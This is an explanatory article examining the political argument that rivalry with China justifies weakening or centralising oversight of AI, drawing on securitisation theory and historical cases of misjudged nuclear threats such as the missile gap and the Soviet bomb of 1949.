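# Invoking a Foreign Rival to Justify Decisions About AI

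## What is the argument from a foreign rival?

The rivalry argument is the claim that a foreign competitor is so close and so dangerous that domestic decisions about artificial intelligence must be freed from ordinary limits or put under special control. Politicians and company executives use it to oppose safety laws and to ask for public money. The competitor is usually China, because most people who make the argument are American and the United States and China lead the field. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes China's rise to a broad national effort, with state-backed industrial policy, strong technology firms and a vast home market. The United States still has an advantage in computing power, as Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026.

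In one well-known use of the argument, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, telling Trump that "America must win the AI war". At the time, Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, a $14 billion company that supplied other firms with data to train their models, as Albergotti reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (2025).

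In that letter, which Scale AI posted online, Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were, and that on its current path America risked "falling and staying behind". He then made five requests. He wanted the government to outspend China on putting AI to use, and to shift its AI budget from algorithms (about 90% of the total, by his figures) to computing power and data. He also asked for a review of the regulations that affect the AI workforce, for federal agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2027, and for cheap energy. The last request was for safety "without stifling innovation". Under that heading, he recommended testing the most advanced models and wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, to work out how.

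The letter therefore does not call for scrapping oversight. Wang was blunter in conversation with Albergotti: "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." This ranking matters only where the two goals conflict, and Wang did not argue that they do.

### The five steps

Written out in full, the rivalry argument goes like this:

1. A hostile rival wants the same technology.
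2. The rival is close behind.
3. Whoever leads will gain a lasting advantage.
4. Oversight at home would cost the lead.
5. So the government should waive the oversight, or centralise control of AI.

Hardly anyone states all five. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected an emergency halt to AI development, saying, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). His remark conveys that the rival is close and that stopping would let it get ahead, but listeners have to infer that being overtaken would be lasting or disastrous. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", said in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that overregulation could lose it that lead, as Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to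 China* (2026).

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct and then criticize a more ambitious version of the argument, which favors hurrying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). They identify four assumptions behind it: (1) AGI is feasible soon; (2) controlling AGI while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly; (3) a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and (4) someone else is racing for it, or will be. On these assumptions, a nation's priorities should be to avoid slowing its own developers and to try to slow its rivals'.

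They also present the reasoning as a game between two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains why someone might sincerely regret the race and still want to run it. Only the order of the numbers matters, but changing that order can change the best choice. If racing alone carries enough risk of an accident to bring the 4 below 3, holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back, and the decision depends on what the rival is really doing.

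### Why one step can hold and the next fail

A country can want a technology badly and still be far from having it. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is evidence of its aims but not of how close it is to achieving them. "The same technology" is also ambiguous. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers care more about several other contests, such as making models efficient, than about a single race to AGI. A rival might be level on cheap, widely used models and well behind on whatever technology is supposed to be decisive.

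Even if the rival really is close, a new lead may not last, because a rival often stays close by copying. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024 without explaining much about how it worked, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the approach four months later. Rivals can read published papers, hire researchers, steal files, or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). If that is why China is close, a new American lead should erode too. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares the situation to the atomic bomb, on which the United States could not keep its monopoly.

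Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. Stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have stayed in a few hands for decades, which they attribute to factories, capital and know-how that can't be downloaded. The more serious objection is that AI may come to improve itself, in which case a few months' head start could compound into a permanent gap. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because hardware and electricity would still limit the pace. But a lead of six to nine months would matter most in this scenario, and anyone who relies on so small a lead probably needs something like it to be true.

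Whether oversight would shrink the American lead depends on the kind of oversight. Johnson was talking about a moratorium, which would obviously take time, but a duty to report test results need not take much. A two-week test would use up less than a tenth of a six-month lead, even if all other work stopped while it ran. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, accepts the rivalry but rejects the trade-off. He said that Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats without "in any way harming our ability to stay ahead", according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). Oversight might even help preserve the lead. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises a case that China's progress is closely tied to the American pace, so that regulating American companies would slow both countries.

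The last step, unlike the others, is a judgement about what to do. Oversight might reduce the lead and still be worthwhile. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but they note that every advanced economy weighs technological leadership against other concerns when it regulates prescription drugs, cars or toxic chemicals. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to compete fiercely, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss this passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

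Another problem is that the conclusion contains two opposing policies. Waiving oversight leaves companies freer, while centralising control gives more power to the state or to whoever runs the central project. Senator Ted Cruz wants to beat China by out-innovating it, not by saddling developers with European-style rules. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, considered the same rival in 2024 and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Chip sales divide people in a similar way. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes selling chips to China as "mortgaging our future". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agrees that the most advanced chips should stay under control but sees an opportunity in spreading American technology around the world.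 Someone who accepts every claim about China still needs a reason to prefer one of these policies to its opposite.

Doubt also accumulates across the steps of the argument. Someone who gives each of the four factual steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance. This doesn't refute the argument, because people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely, and 41% is a high chance if the danger is permanent domination by a hostile power. But the same reasoning applies to accidents with AI itself, which the oversight is partly meant to guard against.

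### Sincere, strategic and mixed use

Many people believe the argument. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin rejects much of the race story but grants that Washington's strategy reflects genuine concerns. Others have noticed that the argument is effective. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls this an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

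A speaker uses the argument sincerely when they make a request out of fear of the rival and would drop the request if the rival disappeared. The use is strategic when the speaker wants the result anyway and cites the rival because that reason is most likely to persuade the audience. Often the motives are mixed, and the speaker both fears the rival and profits from the proposed remedy.

Someone can use the argument strategically without lying. Suppose a homeowner who wants to keep a sea view objects to a new block of flats on the grounds that it will worsen traffic. The homeowner may believe this and may well be right, but the traffic is a pretext, a stated reason that isn't the one driving the decision. Similarly, an executive can accurately report that Chinese models are catching up, and use that fact against a testing law that the executive would oppose even if China had no models. Even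 when every statement is true, the selection of evidence suffers, because a speaker who starts from the result has little reason to mention evidence on the other side.

Outsiders find this hard to correct because the people who know most about how far ahead American companies are tend to work for those companies. Rendall and colleagues think some promoters of the race story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. They compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign dangers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes that many prominent promoters stand to gain directly, in ways that include investments and permissive rules. Those gains give them an incentive to promote the story but don't show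 that they promote it for that reason.

Wang's case shows how hard it is to separate conviction from self-interest. In April 2025 he told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, in *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025), that the AI race was "neck-and-neck" and that the country that wins on data would almost certainly win it. He asked for a National AI Data Reserve and for public investment in data. His company, Scale, sold data and already had defence contracts. But Wang had also warned about Chinese AI for years, and he grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the national laboratory. He told the committee that he had left university to start Scale because almost nobody in the field was thinking seriously about data. Someone who built a company on that belief would be sincere in telling Congress that data is decisive, and would also make money if Congress agreed. His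 motives seem mixed. Judging them doesn't show whether he is right about China, so readers still need to check each step of his argument.

### Accountability and the institutions involved

Accountability is the duty of decision-makers to give reasons, disclose evidence and face correction by legislatures, courts, regulators or voters. Most people rely on it without using the word. A food company prints the ingredients on the packet, and a drug company runs trials before it sells a pill. A judge can overturn an agency's decision if the agency broke the law in making it, and voters can remove the politicians who appointed the agency's head.

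The rivalry argument can be used against several kinds of check on AI. Fear of helping the rival counts against disclosure. The need for speed counts against testing, such as the safety tests that SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, would have required companies to run before releasing powerful models. A sense of emergency makes courts and votes seem dispensable. Gilad Abiri writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that policymakers who conflate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Security scholars use the term securitisation for the wider process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival that warrants measures outside normal politics.

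Four American policy instruments come up often in these disputes. One is the executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. On his first day back in office, Trump canceled an order by Joe Biden that had required AI companies to report on safety.

Export controls are government limits on selling or sharing technology abroad. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. The Trump administration later loosened some of them, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chip under certain conditions, and then in November 2026 issued a rule on remote access to American technology. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary, values the restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese possession at $10 billion, which suggests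 that enforcement is incomplete. Because export controls regulate American companies, they are a case where fear of China leads to more regulation.

Federal preemption means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters for AI because the states have done most of the regulating, as Wu describes in *Techno-Federalism* (2025). Wang asked Congress for a single federal standard, citing more than 700 state bills in 2024. Preemption need not weaken oversight if a strict federal law replaces varied, weak state laws, but it would if the federal government banned state rules without replacing them.

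The super PAC Leading the Future opposes policies that, in its words, "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as Transformer reports. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched the group in August 2025, and it then raised more than $100 million. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with their campaigns.

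## How does treating a technology as a security matter weaken ordinary checks?

Legislators usually make rules for a technology by bargaining. They weigh safety against cost, hear from the people affected and change the rules later if they got them wrong. If they come to believe that the country's survival is at stake, they may let the government do things they would otherwise forbid. Scholars call this change securitisation. The standard account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who are known as the Copenhagen School.

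They start from the idea that people do things with words. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, repeats the book's comparison with betting, making a promise and naming a ship, which philosophers call speech acts because a person does them by saying the words. An official who calls something a threat to national survival likewise claims a right to handle it by unusual means. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes the book's definition of securitisation as a move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

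In this account, a securitising actor says that a referent object, meaning whatever needs protection, faces an existential threat, and asks an audience to accept extraordinary measures. This speech is called a securitising move. It succeeds if the audience accepts it, and audiences often don't.

### One statement, part by part

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. They wrote on behalf of its 15 members, a bipartisan group of technologists, executives, security professionals and academics.

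In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warn that China will overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes a starker line from the report itself, that American technological predominance is under threat "for the first time since World War II". Schmidt and Work present the "prosperity, security, and welfare" of Americans as at stake, along with individual liberty, because they call the contest "a values competition". They address Congress and the President but say China's progress "should concern all Americans".

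The fifth part fits less well. Schmidt and Work ask for a technology council in the White House, an academy to train digital specialists for government, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and $40 billion for research. These requests are large, but none of them breaks a rule. The precedent Schmidt and Work cite is the interstate highway system, which Dwight Eisenhower and a Democratic Congress funded by passing a law. Congress later used an ordinary vote to fund chip factories too, in the CHIPS Act of August 2022. They also don't quite say that the country might not survive. On a strict reading, then, the letter is a borderline case, because it attaches alarming language to fairly normal proposals. But someone could use the same description of China to argue for suspending a testing law.

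### How the checks give way

Secrecy probably does the most damage, because ordinary checks depend on information. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a scheme from research on climate policy in which threat language justifies "secrecy" and "unconstrained action". If an intelligence agency classifies its estimate of how close China is in AI, a senator, journalist or judge who doubts that China is close has nothing to test the claim against. The agency may have a good reason, since publishing the estimate could expose a source. But it could give the same reason if the estimate were weak, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

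Claims of urgency are used to justify deciding before the evidence is in. Schmidt and Work concede that much remains to be learned about AI, but write that "big decisions need to be made now". They cite Henry Kissinger's observation that leaders have the most room to act when they know the least. Waiting for certainty can be a serious mistake, but this dilemma applies to almost any new technology, so it doesn't help identify which decisions are urgent. Hearings, public consultation and trial periods are easy to cut when time seems short. Legislators can keep some control by giving an urgent measure an expiry date, provided they are later willing to let it expire.

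Deferring to security agencies on AI gives them decisions that ordinary regulators might otherwise make. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe growing involvement in AI by the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency and its office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. These agencies know things about cyberattacks and weapons that a consumer regulator doesn't. But they do much of their work in secret, and American judges often defer to the executive on national security, so a company or citizen may find it harder to challenge their reasoning in court than an ordinary regulator's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not show that anyone has deferred to these agencies on AI, and an agency can help oversee AI without such deference.

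The last route is to make critics look disloyal. Schmidt and Work do this only faintly, when they write that this is "not a time for abstract criticism of industrial policy". Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which sells software to the American military, went much further in February 2025, when he told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). If the country is at war, a person who wants to delay a new weapon for testing seems to be helping the enemy, and has to prove their loyalty before anyone will discuss the test.

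### Racialised images of China

Some people have more trouble proving their loyalty than others. Kerry McInerney, who studies the ethics of AI, argues that American talk of an AI arms race revives what Europeans and Americans once called the "Yellow Peril", the fear of being overrun by people from East Asia. McInerney calls the new version the "Yellow Techno-Peril".

McInerney used daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023 for phrases such as "AI arms race" and selected articles for close reading. One recurring pattern is to treat a contest between two governments as a clash between two civilisations. An American general, Richard Moore, suggested in 2023 that the United States would use military AI more ethically because it is a "Judeo-Christian society". A journalist traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius. Another pattern is to treat anyone of Chinese descent as an extension of the Chinese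 state. McInerney's main example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review found that the programme had grown to cover almost any case with a link to China, and that 88% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage.

McInerney also compares China with Japan, which was a democracy and an American ally in the 1980s but still attracted similar images when its carmakers did well. This suggests that the hostility doesn't depend entirely on what the rival's government is like. China, however, is a military rival with an authoritarian government, so some hostility to it needs no racial explanation, and McInerney accepts that criticism of its repression is legitimate. The method is also limited, because a search for "AI arms race" will find articles about an arms race, and close reading can't show how common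 the racial images are in coverage as a whole. The 88% figure is hard to interpret without knowing who was committing the offences.

The argument matters for accountability even if racial images are only one factor. Researchers who read Chinese and know people in Chinese laboratories are well placed to correct exaggerated claims about those laboratories. If they expect such contacts to bring suspicion, some will keep quiet.

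### Routine administration and chosen audiences

Security thinking spreads through routine work as well as dramatic speeches, according to a second group of scholars, the Paris School, who study practices such as running databases, screening travellers and operating surveillance equipment. On this view, an official can turn a student into a security problem by adding a question to a visa form, without any politician declaring an emergency. Pascale Fung, who directed an AI research centre in Hong Kong, told Elegant (2019), in *Collaborate or Isolate?*, that American visa restrictions on Chinese students and scientists affected research much more than trade embargoes did. Legislators and reporters are likely to notice an embargo but may never see a change in how consular staff handle applications, and that change can remain in place long after the original alarm has passed.

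E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* also criticizes the Copenhagen School's original theory for treating the audience as simply giving or refusing its acceptance. Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, pays more attention to how a speaker wins that acceptance, by choosing metaphors, analogies, stereotypes and emotions that suit the listeners and their circumstances. An American who compares a Chinese AI model to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, relies on listeners already knowing what followed its launch.

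A security claim may have several audiences, and they don't all matter equally. Paul Roe, who studied Britain's decision to invade Iraq, distinguishes among the roles that the public, officials and policymakers play in accepting such a claim. For AI, this means public scepticism might offer little protection, because an exemption from a safety rule can go ahead if a few committee members and agency heads accept the reason for it.

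### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure how Americans talk about AI and security. They collected 25 "speech acts" from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

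They distinguish threat language from risk language. Threat language identifies an enemy, stresses urgency and supports exceptional measures. Risk language describes harms that may have many causes and no particular culprit, and it supports precautions, monitoring and regulation. Two of the 25 texts used neither. One was a 2024 State Department statement on AI and development, which identified no enemy and nothing that needed protection.

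In this collection, people writing about an adversary hardly ever discussed regulation in the same passage. "Risk" appeared 1,135 times and "adversary" 255 times, but "regulation" occurred together with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" only once. Since "risk" is about four and a half times as common as "adversary", there would have been about 15 pairings with "adversary" if writers had linked regulation to both equally readily. "Militarisation", by contrast, occurred with "risk" 27 times and with "adversary" 18 times.

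The contrast is clearest between Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the NSCAI report. Regulation made up 20.32% of all codings in the order and 3.34% in the report, while militarisation rose from 1.60% in the order to 10.67% in the report. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also count 696 references to China in the NSCAI report.

They cite the commission's interim report of November 2019, but this is almost certainly a mistake, and the figures very probably describe the final report. NSCAI's *Interim report* (2019) is 96 pages long, so 696 references would mean more than seven per page, and Elegant's article at the time put the number at "more than 50". NSCAI's *Final report* (2021) has 751 pages, so the same count would mean just under one per page. The difference matters because the interim report was milder in places. In it, the commission wanted the United States and China to work together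 on standards for responsible AI, and held that any protection of America's lead must preserve free inquiry.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest, as one explanation, that threat language might go with Donald Trump's first administration and risk language with Biden's, though they call the evidence inconclusive. The corrected date also matters here, because the final report came out in March 2021, when Biden was already president, although the commissioners had done most of the work under Trump. A 2020 order by Trump on trustworthy AI in government is also closer to risk language.

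Their other explanation, that institutions talk the way their jobs require, seems stronger. Congress had told the commission to address "national security and defense needs", as NSCAI's *Interim Report* records, so its members could hardly have avoided military subjects. An order that instructs civilian agencies to write rules will naturally talk a lot about regulation. Some of the contrast between the two documents therefore comes from their different assignments. A very long report can also dominate the totals in a collection of 25 texts, which makes the pairings less reliable than they look. The counts cover only language, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not study whether threat language later led to weaker oversight.

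Governments can use the same word to mean different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. They looked for words that appeared within about 15 words of "safety" more often than expected by chance. In the European texts, the most strongly associated word was "health", as in product safety law. In the American texts it was "robustness", followed by "reliability", which are both engineering terms. In the Chinese texts it was "stability".

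Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under one name. Part of the gap comes from translation, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The American texts also included Biden's order, which is no longer in force. But the finding is still a reason to be careful with claims that a rival does or doesn't care about "AI safety". A Chinese rule on *anquan* may require a company to label generated content, and an American reader may learn little from it about whether anyone tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. Jinghan Zeng has studied securitisation inside China as a subject of its own.

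### Why a nation tends to win out over humanity

The referent object, meaning the thing said to need protection, doesn't have to be a country. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its referent object is humanity. Buzan and Wæver call securitisation on behalf of humanity or another very large group macrosecuritisation, and it can gather many smaller security concerns under one larger danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that most of the technical and scientific texts in their collection were of this kind. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay was an exception because he wanted to protect the "free world", with the United States as its representative and China as the main danger.

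When protecting the nation competes with protecting humanity, the nation usually has the advantage. Buzan and Wæver argued in 2009 that states and civilisations last better as objects of protection because each faces a clearly defined outsider, which strengthens its members' sense of who they are. Humanity has no such outsider, and an AI system that might one day escape control is harder to picture as an enemy than a government with an army. In a 2023 dissertation on earlier attempts to securitise dangers to humanity, Nathan Sears blamed most of the failures on rivalry between great powers, whose governments put their own power and security first.

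A national government can approve spending, pass laws and give orders to its own companies, but nobody has comparable authority to act for humanity. A macrosecuritisation therefore needs the agreement of the same powers that regard each other as threats. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe an extreme outcome, in which a country attacks a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead.

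### Returning to ordinary politics

Wæver generally prefers desecuritisation, which Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* describes as returning an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary political debate. The Copenhagen School held that security "should be seen as a negative" (quoted by E-International Relations) because people resort to it when normal politics has failed to deal with a problem. Wæver also warned that states may use securitisation to expand their own power without justification.

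Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour a gradual version of this for AI, from threat language to risk language and eventually to normal politics. They note that many proposed rules need no emergency, and cite the safety reporting in Biden's order, which resembles duties that drug companies and aircraft makers have long had. The example is imperfect because Biden imposed the duty under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. A president who can't get a safety rule through Congress may use security powers even if the rule is routine.

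Risk language also has drawbacks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say it can spread a vague, lasting sense of insecurity and encourage people to monitor their own behaviour. Officials can also keep managing a risk indefinitely, whereas an emergency can end.

A more basic objection is that securitisation theory gives no way of telling whether a threat is real. It explains how security claims gain acceptance, and a true claim can gain acceptance in the same way as a false one. Someone warning of a real surprise attack would also name a threat, an object to protect and an urgent remedy. So calling the rivalry argument a securitising move classifies the argument but does not refute it. The theory also provides no test for when treating an issue as an emergency is justified, though other writers have proposed moral tests.

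Security framing can also produce useful safeguards, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more favourable to it than Wæver in this respect. They imagine a government that fears biological weapons and therefore makes AI developers limit what their models can do in biology, or tightens the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The government would be acting to protect its own country, but it would make other countries safer too. They also cite the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which they say was meant to keep such weapons from spreading to adversaries. States first gave up these programmes for national reasons and later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention.

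Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the results depend less on whom a government wants to protect than on how it describes the danger and what it does about it. A government worried about Chinese theft might require companies to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This would also help keep the weights from criminals and terrorists. But it could make independent testing harder, because outside researchers sometimes need access to the weights to find a model's flaws.

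## What do earlier weapons rivalries show about misjudged threats?

Securitisation theory offers no way to tell whether a threat is real. Historians can sometimes tell decades later, once governments have opened their files, by comparing what officials feared with what the rival had. In two famous nuclear cases Americans overestimated the rival, and in a third they underestimated it.

### The German bomb

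Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. That fear was a major reason for starting the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb. The fear was sensible at the time, since nobody outside Germany knew how far the Germans had got.

The Allies later sent an intelligence unit, the Alsos mission, into Europe behind their armies to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. In November 1944 its scientists found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near one. The United States continued its own project anyway. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

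Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Manhattan Project from Britain, wanted the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one, according to his *Rotblat Account*. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, according to Holdren's *Retrospective*.

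Rotblat asked colleagues who had also joined the project because of Germany why they stayed. The most common answer was that they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He was writing some forty years later and doesn't vouch for the exact words, so this is weak evidence of what the government intended. But the project clearly continued after the reason many people had joined no longer applied.

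Few of Rotblat's colleagues had to confront his argument. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving.

### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. This supposed lead was called the missile gap. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection published by the CIA, reprints a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan that traces the belief to an earlier mistake about bombers.

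At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers. Air Force analysts assumed the Soviets had about twice as many, and by 1956 the official forecast was that they would have 500 within four or five years. CIA economists studied the bombers' tail numbers and found planes numbered 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 but none from 15 to 19, which suggested that the factory built them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

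The two sides were still arguing when the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. The intelligence agencies dropped the bomber forecast and in November predicted that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan writes that Air Force Intelligence had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. The analysts had based their forecasts on the assumption that the Soviets wanted enough weapons to destroy a long list of American targets, and they kept that assumption after they lost the evidence about bombers.

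Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a secret CIA history that the agency released in 2011, compare a forecast issued in February 1960 with the number of launchers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
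| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high.

High estimates of Soviet missile strength were useful to several groups and individuals. The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers of its own. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, and in 1958 he told his former boss, Senator Stuart Symington, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, took the charge to President Eisenhower. An interagency committee found no evidence for it and thought Lanphier's sources had probably counted tests of shorter-range missiles. John Kennedy still made the missile gap a major issue in the 1960 election, as an intelligence official recalls in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*.

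Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because an aide had looked into what became of the missing bombers. But some of his evidence came from the U-2 spy plane, which he kept secret even from Congress. Symington and most of his Democratic colleagues heard only the Air Force's figures. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, thought they were being cautious when they checked their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 missiles. They didn't know that other American agencies expected about 50.

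Lowering the forecast also drew suspicion. When Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, defended the February 1960 figures before the Senate, Lyndon Johnson said that members would ask why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had made things worse in 1959 by boasting that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, a claim CIA analysts believed.

Satellite photographs settled the argument. The first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In June 1961 the agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, though CIA (1961) analysts admitted that they relied much more on indirect evidence for missiles than for bombers. By September the agencies had better photographs, and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had told them that Khrushchev was bluffing.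 The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that they cut the estimate to 10–25, while the Air Force held out for about 50. By then the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

The Soviet threat was real, however. The same analysts counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. They also correctly predicted that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963. The build-up Americans had feared did come, but later and on a much smaller scale.

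### The Soviet bomb of 1949

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts. In October 1946, CIA analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets exploded a bomb. They repeated it again on 20 September, after an American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the test (Burr, 2009). President Truman announced the news three days later.

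The analysts had relied on their estimate of the Soviet uranium supply. Geological surveys from before the war suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the analysts believed that Western export controls were keeping equipment out. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviets 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to make uranium metal. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of it a year. The analysts worked out that this much calcium implied two large reactors, but they reasoned that the Soviets couldn't have enough uranium to run them and concluded that the programme was going badly.

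They also based their estimate of the Soviet timetable on the American project. But the Soviets already knew that a bomb would work, and they had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which Burr says saved them a year or two.

The surprise helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for a huge rise in military spending, and Burr argues that the bomb emboldened Stalin to back North Korea's invasion of the South. A senator called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate". The CIA abolished the office responsible in late 1950, and critics cited the forecast more than any other failure. Analysts could naturally have concluded that guessing high was safer, though nobody has shown that this lesson caused the missile gap.

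### Why exaggeration pays

Political scientists call one kind of error threat inflation. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs of it:

- claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
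- worst-case claims on many questions that have little to do with one another
- a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence
- circular reasoning

Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, showed at least the last of these. They argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries, and they treated the failure to find any as evidence that the missiles were well hidden. The CIA's overestimates look more like honest mistakes. Its analysts saw the Soviets testing an ICBM and assumed they would deploy it widely, but Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model.

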